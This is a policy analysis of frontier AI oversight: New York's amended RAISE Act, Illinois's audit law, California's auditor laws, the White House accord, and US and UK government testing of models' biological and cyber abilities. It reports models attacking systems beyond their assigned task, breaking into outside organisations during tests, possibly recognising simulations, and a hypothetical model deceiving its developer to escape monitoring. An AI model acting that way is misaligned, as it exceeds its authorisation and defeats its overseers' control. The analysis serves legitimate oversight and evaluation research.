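New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services to implement the act. The office receives companies' reports and can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models. Large frontier developers pay its costs.

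These developers also need a current disclosure statement on file with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the act does not expressly require the statement to include anything about what the company's models can do. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

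Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Members of the public can report incidents too, so an outside researcher who found evidence that a model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring could tell the office without waiting for the company to agree that this was an incident.

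Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can propose another schedule, but the office must agree to it, which California does not require.

Unlike California's law, the New York act has no section on whistleblowers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the Attorney General's office has publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers, but a portal does not protect an employee from dismissal.

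### Could the office require better evidence?

The office could probably require a developer to disclose more about the evidence for a finding, but probably could not require it to improve its testing of the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as broad. Section 1429 allows the office to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements for information" if it determines that these would help safety and transparency.

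A publication rule could therefore require every transparency report to state how long the testers worked, which tools they used, whether they trained the model further, how many failures were refusals and what safety margin the company applied. A company would have a weak argument that "consider" does not mean "adopt", because the Act's previous sentence gives the office the power to adopt rules.

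The office would find it harder to justify requiring at least 20 days of testing or further training of the model. Such a rule would govern how companies test rather than what they report, and the act lets companies define their own thresholds and assessments. The office would have to argue that the rule implements the act, even though the act sets no testing standard.

A rule restoring the replicable test records falls between the two. Developers would object that lawmakers had just removed that duty, and New York courts sometimes strike down rules that decide policy questions that belong to the legislature. The office could answer that the same amendment gave it an open-ended power to require more reporting. The rule would be more likely to survive if it required companies to report the details of their tests than if it only required them to keep records.

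The disclosure statement is another possible route, because it must contain "all the information required by the office". But the act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might limit the office to similar information.

### Penalties and who enforces them

Published figures for the penalties differ because they come from different texts. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* gives a maximum of $30 million, which was the original penalty for a repeat violation. The fines of up to $3 million a day in PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* belong to a new bill that has not become law. The enacted text contains these penalties:

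| Failure by a large frontier developer | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a compliant document | Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Making a misleading statement | Attorney General, in court | The same |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | Attorney General, in court | The same |
| Not following its own framework | Attorney General, in court | The same |
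| Not filing a disclosure statement, or not correcting false information in it | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Not paying its share of the office's costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |

The original penalties were ten times as high, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. If a court counted one first violation and two later ones, the maximum total would have been $70 million under the original version and is $7 million under the amended one. The daily penalty for failing to file comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

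The loss of court orders matters more for a disputed finding. The original bill let the Attorney General seek an injunction, so a court could have ordered a company to withdraw its model or add safeguards. The amended penalty section allows only monetary penalties. Because the act preserves existing remedies, the Attorney General can still seek orders under New York's older laws against fraud and repeated illegality in business. As in California, private parties cannot sue under the act itself.

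### A weak biological test under both versions

The three-day test from the California examples shows the difference between the two versions of the Act. The company's biological threshold was 60 out of 100 laboratory tasks, and the customer version of the model completed 41 and refused 30 when given plain prompts. Suppose the company discloses all this, reports that it found no dangerous biological ability, and releases the model with ordinary filters.

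Under the original Act, the Attorney General asks for the safety protocol and finds no procedure in it for testing a modified model. That is already a violation, because the protocol had to describe one. The Attorney General then obtains the test records and hires a university laboratory to repeat the test. The laboratory first reproduces the score of 41, which shows that the company reported its test accurately. It then trains a version of the model to stop refusing, and that version completes 68 tasks.

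The Attorney General can now ask a court to order stronger filters. The company argues that a score of 68 on written tasks doesn't show an unreasonable risk, and that an attack is not a probable consequence of the release. It might win on the second point. But the court has to consider whether the release was safe enough, so the company cannot end the case by showing that it described its test honestly.

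The company has probably complied with the amended act, as it would have with California's law, because it disclosed the weaknesses of its test. If its framework promised only "appropriate capability testing", it may have kept that promise too. The Attorney General could argue that such a framework lacks the required detail, but winning would lead to a fine and perhaps a better framework, and the model would stay on sale. The Attorney General's office might never learn of the 68, because the act gives officials no express right to test the model.

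### What New York has put in place

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A model released before then will not need a New York transparency report unless its developer substantially modifies it, but the developer's framework must cover it from that date.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by that date. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes guidance from the Department of Financial Services that makes the internal-use summaries due within 30 days after each quarter ends, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 is due by 30 April. The office does not appear to have proposed any rules on what evidence developers must disclose.

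Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company, became the office's first full-time employee in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that existing department staff were already working on the act and that more would join. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI safety unit to lead her office's enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

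A new research centre at Binghamton University may provide technical expertise. It will test advanced models and help the office review companies' frameworks, with more than 80 scientists contributing and using the state's computing power. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If its researchers have only the customer version of a closed model, they will have the usual difficulty telling whether it is refusing a task or can't do it. They can test downloadable models much more thoroughly.

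### Should New York have kept the original standard?

Hochul objected mainly that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban. A developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, and no generally accepted test shows how much a model helps someone make a weapon. A judge deciding after an attack might also conclude too quickly that the danger had been obvious.

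AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because detailed rules would fall behind as the technology changes. That is a good reason not to write a test score into a statute, but a weaker argument against the ban. A court can judge what is reasonable by current knowledge without waiting for lawmakers to update the rule, as courts already do in negligence cases involving other technologies.

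The best argument for the dropped ban on releasing dangerous models is that it addressed the danger itself. A company that promises little and describes its weak test honestly can release a dangerous model without breaking the amended act. With the ban in place, that company would have had to worry about whether its finding was right, which would have given it a reason to test more thoroughly or make a precautionary classification.

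Matching California's law also has benefits. A company can use largely the same framework and transparency report in both states, and officials in either state can act if those documents mislead people. But New York gave up some of this uniformity by adding its own deadlines and registration. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of the amended act a "marked departure" from California's. Spangler reports that the White House objects to a patchwork of state laws, so copying most of SB 53 has not ended that dispute.

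Uniformity with California is a poor reason for dropping the test-record requirement in particular. Developers could have kept these records without breaking any California rule, and careful testers keep most of that information anyway. Lawmakers could have removed the vague ban and kept this specific, fairly light duty, which would have let officials see how hard a company had looked for a capability before concluding it was absent.

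State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill in late October 2026 that would go further, known as RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that under the bill, state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' risk assessments and the Attorney General could seek court orders restricting a model's deployment in New York. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers to assess developers' claims critically. The legislature's two-year session ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

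## Illinois's SB 315 and the independent audit

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The audit mainly checks whether the developer kept the promises in its own framework. The audit does not require anyone to establish whether a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is correct.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the act copies the transparency duties in California's SB 53. The independent audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

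### Who may audit, and what they can see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired two such specialists for an earlier project could argue that it qualifies, even if neither of them works on the audit. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

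Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee would. The act also doesn't stop a firm from auditing the same developer for a decade, or from auditing a test it helped design.

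The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for files about biological weapons, but they make it harder to check 100 test transcripts against a published score.

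The act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that the model is necessary material, because financial auditors often repeat a client's procedure to check that it works as described. But repeating a weak test would probably produce the same result. To find out whether the model can do more than the first test showed, the auditor would have to run a better test, and the developer could object that this goes beyond an audit of compliance.

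### What the auditor must conclude

The act calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains duties copied from California on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, and it also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. If the auditor finds deviations, the report must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but these do not cover how to improve testing.

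So under the act, the auditor checks compliance. Section 10 lets the developer set the capability thresholds and choose how to assess whether a model reaches them, so there is no testing standard against which an auditor could report a deviation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* accordingly describes the audits as "compliance audits". Cooley (2026) calls the new requirement "independent verification", which is accurate only if it refers to verifying the developer's conduct. The act mentions verifying claims about models only once, in a rule requiring developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format.

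The auditor may still have to consider the finding itself. If the framework commits the developer to "state-of-the-art elicitation", the auditor has to judge whether the testing met that standard. Because Section 10 includes the ban on misleading statements, the auditor also has to consider whether the developer's public claims fit its evidence.

A compliance audit can cover more than this if the law requires more. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required an annual compliance audit. But it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so auditors would have had to consider whether a release was safe enough.

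### A weak test, followed exactly

Suppose the company from the California and New York examples had described its three-day test in full in its framework, including the plain prompts, the customer version of the model and the threshold of 60 out of 100 tasks. Its staff follow that description exactly. The model again completes 41 tasks and refuses 30, and the company publishes both numbers.

The auditor sees from the transcripts that the model refused 30 tasks and would have reached the threshold if it could have completed 19 of them. But the company did what it promised and described the result honestly, so the auditor has to report substantial compliance.

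The auditor could add a remark that the test cannot distinguish refusal from inability, since the act lists what a report must include but doesn't forbid anything else. The company would have to publish the remark, because the act doesn't allow redactions to avoid embarrassment. But the company also chooses the next year's auditor, and it could try to exclude such remarks in the auditor's contract.

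Small changes to the facts would give the auditor more to report.

| What the company did | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|
| Followed the protocol and described it accurately | Substantial compliance, perhaps with a remark about the weak test |
| Ran only 80 of the 100 tasks | A material deviation, with the company's explanation |
| Promised state-of-the-art elicitation but used plain prompts | A material deviation, if the auditor knows what the state of the art was |
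| Followed the protocol but announced that the model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" | A possible breach of the ban on misleading statements |

The auditor would come closest to judging the finding in the case of the announcement in the last row. The company would have difficulty relying on the good-faith exception, because 30 refusals are a good reason to doubt the statement. An auditor could report this without testing the model.

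### What happens after a bad audit

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act does not require the auditor to warn officials directly. It also sets no deadline for finishing the report, so a developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029, by which time it may have replaced the model.

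Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact it. The act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials obtain them, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to get some of them in other ways, such as by subpoena. If the developer has restricted note-taking, there may be few working papers.

An adverse audit has no legal consequence by itself. The developer does not have to accept the recommendations, retest the model or stop selling it. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties for breaches such as failing to follow a framework, and would have to prove the breach in court. As in New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty section does not provide for court orders to change a product.

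Failing to get an audit is also a violation. If a developer skipped all five audits from 2028 to 2032 and a court counted each as one violation, it would owe at most $13 million. A company with much to hide might prefer paying that to receiving a damaging report, although openly defying the law would also attract attention.

The indirect effects of a bad report could be greater. A published finding that a company skipped a promised test gives the Attorney General a basis for a case. It also makes it risky for executives to keep saying that the company follows its framework, because they could hardly claim to believe that in good faith. An Illinois report could also alert officials in California and New York, who can seek penalties for the same breach under their own laws.

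The company with the three-day test could, however, cite a clean report as evidence of good faith, and customers might take it to mean that an outsider had confirmed the model was harmless.

### California's two laws on auditors

California has chosen to regulate auditors but does not require developers to hire them. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together in September 2026.

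California's SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the methods to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or terminating it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. These organisations should be better qualified to judge a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability than an auditor who meets only Illinois's minimum requirements. But the law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law", so its audits, like Illinois's, focus on compliance.

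According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created compliance standards, as well as "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. The final law contains no such standards for AI systems and expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

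Developers might still want these audits because of a clause about lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a sensible compromise because a developer gets some credit for seeking an audit, but a plaintiff can still show that the audit missed a dangerous capability.

AB 1405 sets rules for auditors' conduct. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill provides for a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than Illinois's and would cover the large consulting contract. Members of the public can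 report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

An earlier version of SB 315 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

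### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments that Trump called corporate "self-policing".

The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

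This wording may allow a deeper check than the Illinois act does. One of the promised controls is to monitor models' capabilities in areas such as biosecurity and chemical threats. Capability tests are meant to detect dangerous abilities, so an evaluator could reasonably conclude that a test that records refusals as inability is not "operating as intended", even if staff followed every step. The company could reply that it intended only to run the test it had written. Nobody outside the company has the authority to settle that dispute, because the accord is voluntary and its reports go to the company's own board committee.

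Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although she has a commercial interest in it because her firm sells accredited AI assurance services.

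| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | What the outsider checks | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and the act's other Section 10 duties | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | No duty to publish audit results |
| California AB 1405 | No | Nothing in itself; it regulates who may audit | The audited company |
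| White House accord | No, but the signatories have promised one | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The company's board committee |

The accord could not easily replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois act lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits and contains standards for reporting critical safety incidents. The accord is voluntary, and none of its four commitments concerns incident reports. The act also requires the federal audits to cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which seems closer to checking the finding than the act's own audit duty is.

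### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Finding enough auditors may be easier than it seems. If ten developers each needed six auditors for three months a year, the work would take 180 person-months, or 15 people working full time. Large audit firms could supply that many people to check documents and interview staff.

People who can recognise a poor biological test are much scarcer. They are also in demand as external evaluators under the EU Code, as government testers and as employees of the developers. Some of the most experienced already work for the developers and would make poor auditors of tests they had helped improve. Illinois's loose competence rule makes it easier to find an auditor, but that auditor might confirm that the company ran 100 tasks and fail to notice that 30 refusals undermine the result.

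The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related problem when it opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses need in order to work.

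The comparison with accounting supports the Chamber's concern. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote, while an Illinois auditor checks a developer's tests largely against the developer's own framework. That is the main reason to expect box-ticking. The audit gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, since an auditor can't easily find a deviation from a promise to test "appropriately".

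Still, an audit of procedures can expose weak evidence, even if the auditor knows no more biology than the company does. A company that knows an outsider will read its transcripts has a reason to record how long its staff tested, what tools they used and which of the model's failures were refusals. An auditor will probably catch a skipped test or a changed score, and may notice that the executive who approved the release also runs the product team.

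The audit is therefore likely to work well against careless or dishonest developers but poorly against one that sincerely follows a bad test. Illinois could narrow that gap by requiring each report to cover whether the test could have detected the dangerous ability if the model had it. The auditor could ask the company to run its test on a model already known to have the ability. If that model also scored 41, the test would provide no evidence that a model lacks the ability.

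Better standards may come from California, where SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify them. The Illinois act already requires auditors to follow "best practices", so they could adopt those standards without an amendment to the act.

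## Government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Government testers run the model themselves, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly read a developer's records. The testers are CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, in the United States and UK AISI, part of the science and technology ministry, in Britain. Both test models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, and neither sells anything to developers. But they need the developer's consent to test a model and have no legal power to stop its release.

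In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes called their findings preliminary because time and resources were limited, and warned that longer testing could have changed the conclusions. The results therefore did not establish the upper limit of either model's abilities.

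### What the agreements cover

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements from August 2024, which CAISI has renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them.

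The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. CAISI says developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. This is an advantage in testing for weapons risks, because a tester who knows from classified work which steps are hard can write tasks that a company could not.

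CAISI's announcement doesn't specify how long testers get, who may publish the results, or what happens if the testers disagree with the developer. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to change.

The White House's August framework may answer some of these questions. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in May the administration was considering a compulsory review before release, but it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the unpublished documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing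 Framework*.

UK AISI's terms with individual developers do not appear to be public either, but the institute publishes many of its results. CAISI had stopped doing so by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |
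| Access | Before and after release, frequently with reduced or no safeguards | Before and after release, with cyber safeguards off in its latest tests |
| Testing time | No public minimum | No public minimum; four days for one model in November 2026 |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Publishes reports, sometimes after the model's release |
| Legal power to delay a release | None | None |
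| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |

The four days fall well short of the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example of appropriate testing time. British testers could get even less time if developers keep their launch dates while following the White House's request to put new models through American review first.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and UK AISI's tests of the model are a good example of what a government tester can establish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the main test, called The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

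Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

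With so few attempts, the rise from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). That uncertainty matters for measuring progress but much less for checking an inability finding, because the first three successes had already disproved any claim that the model cannot carry out such an attack.

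The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI's staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. After these results, a developer could no longer claim that such a model was unable to plan and finish a long attack, and would need other evidence to claim that it was unable to break into a well-guarded bank.

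Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve the results.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

AISI ran another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment. The model Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office part of the network.

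A month later the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version may have lacked the ability, since Anthropic had changed the model in between. But a developer that had relied on the April failure to justify weaker safeguards would have had to reconsider within weeks.

A simple calculation shows how unequal the two kinds of result are. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, it will pass a short test 60% of the time, because the testers may choose the wrong tools or run out of time. If it doesn't, it will pass only 1% of the time, through some fault in the test. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the model has the ability is then

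- after a pass, 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01) ≈ 98%
- after a failure, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

The pass makes it almost certain that the model is dangerous, while the failure leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that it is. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time when testers had more time and better tools, a failure would reduce that chance to about 5%. A developer that cites "testing by a government institute" should therefore also say how long the testers had and what they tried.

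Repeating the test only helps rule out bad luck as the reason the model failed. After ten failures in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). It takes about 300 failures to bring that limit down to 1%. But if the testers gave the model the wrong tools, 300 attempts will mostly repeat the same mistake.

Experienced government testers have concluded too early that an attack wouldn't work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws but initially thought that the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. On further analysis, it combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI was testing a product's defences,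 not a model's dangerous capabilities, but testers make the same inference in both cases when they conclude that something can't be done because they haven't found a way to do it.

### Zero Energy

A success can mislead too, if the test was easier than it looked. UK AISI's latest cyber test has some of this problem.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier simulations for the model to find, but it planted none in this one. The model had to obtain a stored form of the password for the research section's administrator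 account.

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team published the results on 1 December as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what ordinary customers can get the models to do. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

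| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models had some unintended help in these successes. A misconfigured router let them reach internal servers from their starting machine, although they had no passwords. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September onwards.

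The December results therefore refute a claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot take over a hardened network from inside, but not a claim that it cannot break in from outside or avoid a competent security team. AISI plans to test attacks from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

AISI's other caveats, by contrast, are reasons the results may understate the models' abilities. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute considers the results a minimum and thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it has published.

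Testing time also mattered. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days were enough because the model usually finished in less than one. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, and a somewhat weaker model might have needed five. In a four-day test of such a model, AISI would have recorded only failures and could not have determined whether the model was slow or incapable.

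### Forecasts that were too low

AISI had expected that no publicly released model would complete Zero Energy in 2026. It had underestimated progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

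The difference between those estimates is large enough to affect a safety margin. Over six months, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one. If a developer's best model could handle attacks half as long as those at its capability threshold, its best model six months later would still be below the threshold at the slower rate but past it at the faster one. These rates describe the best models over time, so they are weak evidence of how much one model will improve after release. But they are a good reason to test each new model rather than rely on findings about an older one.

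One argument for government testing is that an institute that runs the same tests on models from several companies can measure a trend better than any single developer can. The institute can also publish its forecasts and admit when they were wrong.

### Conduct as well as capability

In September 2026, AISI reported results on both the capability and the conduct of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assigned task without being asked.

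A model that completes an attack unprompted is able to carry one out, so such a result can refute a finding that it can't. The result also bears on the claim that the model will stay within its instructions, which a developer might rely on after conceding that the model is a capable hacker. An ordinary capability test would not show whether the model stays within its instructions, because the testers tell it to attack.

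Evidence about conduct has the same asymmetry. A single unauthorised attack in a simulation shows that a model sometimes attacks without permission. Good behaviour in every run could mean that the model is well behaved, that it recognised the simulation, or that the testers did not tempt it enough.

### Whether the tests have changed a release

There appears to be no public case of either institute's results delaying or preventing a model's release. OpenAI says CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to security improvements, but CAISI found the flaws mainly by testing the product after it was on sale.

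OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the highest cyber level in its safety framework, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the December results support that classification. AISI published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers would have learned of any disagreement only after the model was available to them.

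The closest thing to a public disagreement between a government tester and a developer concerns GPT-5.3-Codex. In CAISI's tests, the model made progress on cyber tasks for hours, which gave some reason to doubt OpenAI's finding about its autonomy. Both results can be correct, because a model can sustain progress on a cyber task and still fail to work independently on other tasks. CAISI's observation is public only because OpenAI included it in the system card.

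Outsiders can't tell what explains the lack of public disputes between testers and developers unless the institutes publish what they told developers before each launch. Developers may usually be right about their models, or they may fix problems privately when testers raise them, which is how a voluntary arrangement ought to work. Testers may also have objected and developers released the models anyway.

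### Testing by consent

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models, in a summer when its models and OpenAI's had broken into outside organisations during tests. It later resumed them. The halt was a sensible precaution, because a capable model in a badly isolated test can harm uninvolved people. But during the halt, outsiders could not work with Anthropic to check new findings about what its models were unable to do in a cyberattack.

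Neither institute could have required Anthropic to continue. The European Commission could at least have demanded access to a model on the EU market once its powers took effect on 2 August. A law could combine caution with access. It could let a developer postpone a dangerous test until it had fixed the isolation, but bar it from relying in the meantime on an untested finding that the model lacks the capability. As far as is publicly known, the voluntary agreements contain no such terms.

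However, a developer may keep consenting to tests even during a dispute with the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and the two sides went to court. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers benefit from these tests in several ways, including free expert work and some credibility, so they have reasons to keep cooperating.

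A government doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025, CAISI tested such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published the results. An institute that has a model's parameters on its own computers can train it to stop refusing requests, examine its internal workings and keep testing for months. The developer can't end the test or demand to approve the report, and other researchers can repeat the work.

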